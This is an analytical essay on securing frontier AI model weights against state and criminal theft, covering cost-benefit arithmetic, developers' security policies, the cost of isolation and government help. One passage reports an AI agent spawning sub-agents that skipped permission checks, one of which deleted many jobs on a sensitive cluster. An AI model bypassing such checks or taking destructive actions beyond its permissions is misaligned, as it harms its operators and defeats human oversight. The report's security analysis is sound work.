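Most software defences fail if the hardware has been tampered with, because they rely on it. If an intelligence service alters a network card before delivery, the card may copy traffic without leaving any sign in the server's logs. To guard against this, a developer would have to inspect equipment, buy it through channels that are hard to predict, or use parts from several makers so that one bad component can't expose everything. Few companies could do this well alone.

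### When the more expensive threat changes places

The choice depends on the chance of a state theft, as an invented example shows. Suppose that criminals breach a developer five times a year and each breach costs it $20 million, for a yearly loss of $100 million. Suppose also that a state has a 2% chance each year of stealing the developer's best model, and that the theft would cost the developer $20 billion. The average yearly loss from state theft is 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million. That is four times the loss to crime, even though the developer would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a state theft.

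If the chance of a state theft is 0.5%, the two average losses are equal. Below that, crime costs more.

To decide how to spend the money, the developer needs to know how much each defence would save, as well as how large the losses are. Suppose routine measures cost $30 million a year, prevent four of the five criminal breaches and cut the state's chance of success by a quarter. They save $80 million on crime alone, so they are worth buying even if no state tries to break in.

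Suppose that defences against states cost another $250 million a year, mostly in slower research, and remove two-thirds of the chance that remains after routine measures. If the chance starts at 2%, routine measures reduce it to 1.5% and the extra defences reduce it to 0.5%. The extra defences then save $200 million, which is less than they cost.

| Yearly chance of a state theft | Average yearly loss from it | Larger average loss | Saved by state-level defences, after routine ones |
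|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | Crime | $10 million |
| 0.5% | $100 million | Equal | $50 million |
| 1% | $200 million | State theft | $100 million |
| 2% | $400 million | State theft | $200 million |
| 5% | $1 billion | State theft | $500 million |

The developer should therefore worry more about states than about criminals above 0.5%, but on these figures it gains from the extra defences only above 2.5%. The 2.5% threshold would fall if the defences were cheaper and rise if they were less effective.

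The developer can't tell from the record which row it is in. Six frontier developers over roughly four years make about 24 company-years. If each company had a 2% chance of losing its model each year, the chance that none of them did would be about 62%. At 0.5%, it would be about 89%. A clean record is therefore more likely than not at either rate, even if every theft became public.

Averages also don't show whether a company could survive a loss. A developer could pay $100 million every year, but a single loss of $20 billion might ruin it. That gives its owners a good reason to buy the extra defences even somewhat below the 2.5% threshold.

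If a theft also cost the rest of the country $40 billion, the defences would be worth their price whenever the chance of theft was above about 0.8%. Between 0.8% and 2.5%, they would be worth buying for the country as a whole, but the company would have no financial reason to buy them. That is the strongest argument for requiring companies to do more, or for using public money to pay part of the bill.

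### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times described security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity.

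Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, but an outsider could miss weaknesses as easily as defences. OpenAI said its defences include AI, according to Newsit.

Anthropic's own account is consistent with the assessments on the main point. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, describes protections at ASL-3, a level on the company's own scale, not RAND's. According to a security blogger's reading of the report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but left sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days out of scope.

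The Risk Report lists ten controls on access to the weights. Some are routine, such as hardware login keys and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Others would also hamper a spy, including a two-person rule for access and limits on outgoing bandwidth that make it slow to copy terabytes. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, the two-person rule has exceptions.

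Some of the routine work is also unfinished. The Risk Report describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. New controls would very likely have blocked the bypass, but Anthropic's monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters. Companies that put off defences against states until the basics are finished may therefore never build them.

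### Which attackers the policies leave out

AI Lab Watch compared the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. Anthropic's was the most explicit about which attackers it excluded. These were state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and insiders who could request access to systems that process the model weights.

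AI Lab Watch points out that the exclusion of insiders probably covers many people, and that a hacker who takes over one of their accounts gains the same access. An outside criminal could therefore count as an insider after one successful phishing email. AI Lab Watch thinks Anthropic added the exception at the last minute because it couldn't meet the older standard, but that explanation is a guess.

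Google recommended security levels that rise with a model's abilities, from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4. The highest level applied once AI research was almost fully automated. By implication, the plan did not cover the strongest state operations, which only SL5 addresses. OpenAI described general security themes for models with "High" capabilities but did not say which attackers it meant to stop. AI Lab Watch thought the themes sounded like SL2 or slightly better, though the wording was too vague to confirm this.

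Nobody can show that a company has broken a vague policy, which is one advantage of writing one. Anthropic's exclusions drew more criticism than OpenAI's silence, although customers and officials can learn much more from them.

In its newer policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry keep the risk from stolen weights low even if malicious insiders have high levels of access, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic's current protections don't meet that standard. The same protections cover an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the Risk Report, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and used only by Anthropic's staff.

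Anthropic plans "moonshot" security projects against the world's best-resourced attackers, and intends to complete significant ones by the time automation has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic thinks AI is already speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of two, so the doubling could be less than a couple of years away. If AI Lab Watch is right about how long the strongest defences take, the projects would already have to be well under way to finish in time. The August report described some progress, which thezvi called marginal.

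Anthropic also expects protection to get harder. It is bringing in computing power from several providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to distil its models or use them anonymously.

### What stronger defences cost

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. The Free Press Journal (2026) adds that these measures could slow model development.

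Those measures slow work down. An AI researcher may install a new open-source library in the morning, run an experiment with it in the afternoon and send the results to a colleague on another team. SL4's limits on outgoing data could delay large files. At SL5, somebody would have to inspect the library before it entered the network, and the colleague might not have permission to read the results. Coding agents that rely on outside services could be used only if they ran inside the closed network.

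Nobody cited here gives a figure for the delay. AI Lab Watch considers SL5 very costly, mainly because it would slow development, but says it doesn't know the details. The $250 million in the example above could be far too low. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on research would lose $500 million a year if isolation made that spending 5% less productive.

A company that adopted SL5 alone would fall behind rivals that didn't, except perhaps in winning favour with the US government. All three policies in AI Lab Watch's comparison allowed for this. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and both promised to say so publicly. Google described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on others.

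A developer can reduce the cost by choosing what to start now. AI Lab Watch expects AI to greatly speed up some security work before anyone needs SL5, so it suggests that companies focus on work that AI won't speed up much and work that lets AI do more later. AI probably won't speed up data centre construction, custom hardware or staff vetting much, but it might soon rewrite old software to remove its flaws. The slow work needs builders, hardware designers and investigators, while basic security needs engineers to rotate keys and fix permissions on the existing network, so the two programmes compete more for money than for people.

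### The case for government help

Rosen argued that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise that only the government has. A company that knows which supplier a foreign intelligence service has compromised can replace one part instead of inspecting thousands. Government investigators could also check people for foreign ties in ways that an employer can't.

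Neuberger went further and said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A common requirement would impose the same delay on every developer it covered, so none would fall behind the others by improving its security. An American rule wouldn't bind foreign developers, so American companies could still lose some of their lead.

Companies can't easily solve this by agreement, because they can't see each other's defences. AI Lab Watch notes that a developer can't demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so each company would suspect the others of doing less than they agreed. An inspector with access to all of them could check their security without publishing details that would help a thief. RAND's assessments are a poor substitute because they are made from outside the companies.

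Government involvement also has drawbacks. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newest models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer, according to RUSI, which warns that companies dealing with Washington one at a time have little power to resist its terms. A developer that asks officials to help protect its weights may find it harder to refuse such orders later.

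Intelligence agencies have decades of experience with recruited insiders and tampered equipment, which most AI companies lack. But official expertise doesn't guarantee good security either, as the November 2026 breaches at the FBI and CIA showed. Government advice to companies will sometimes be bad.
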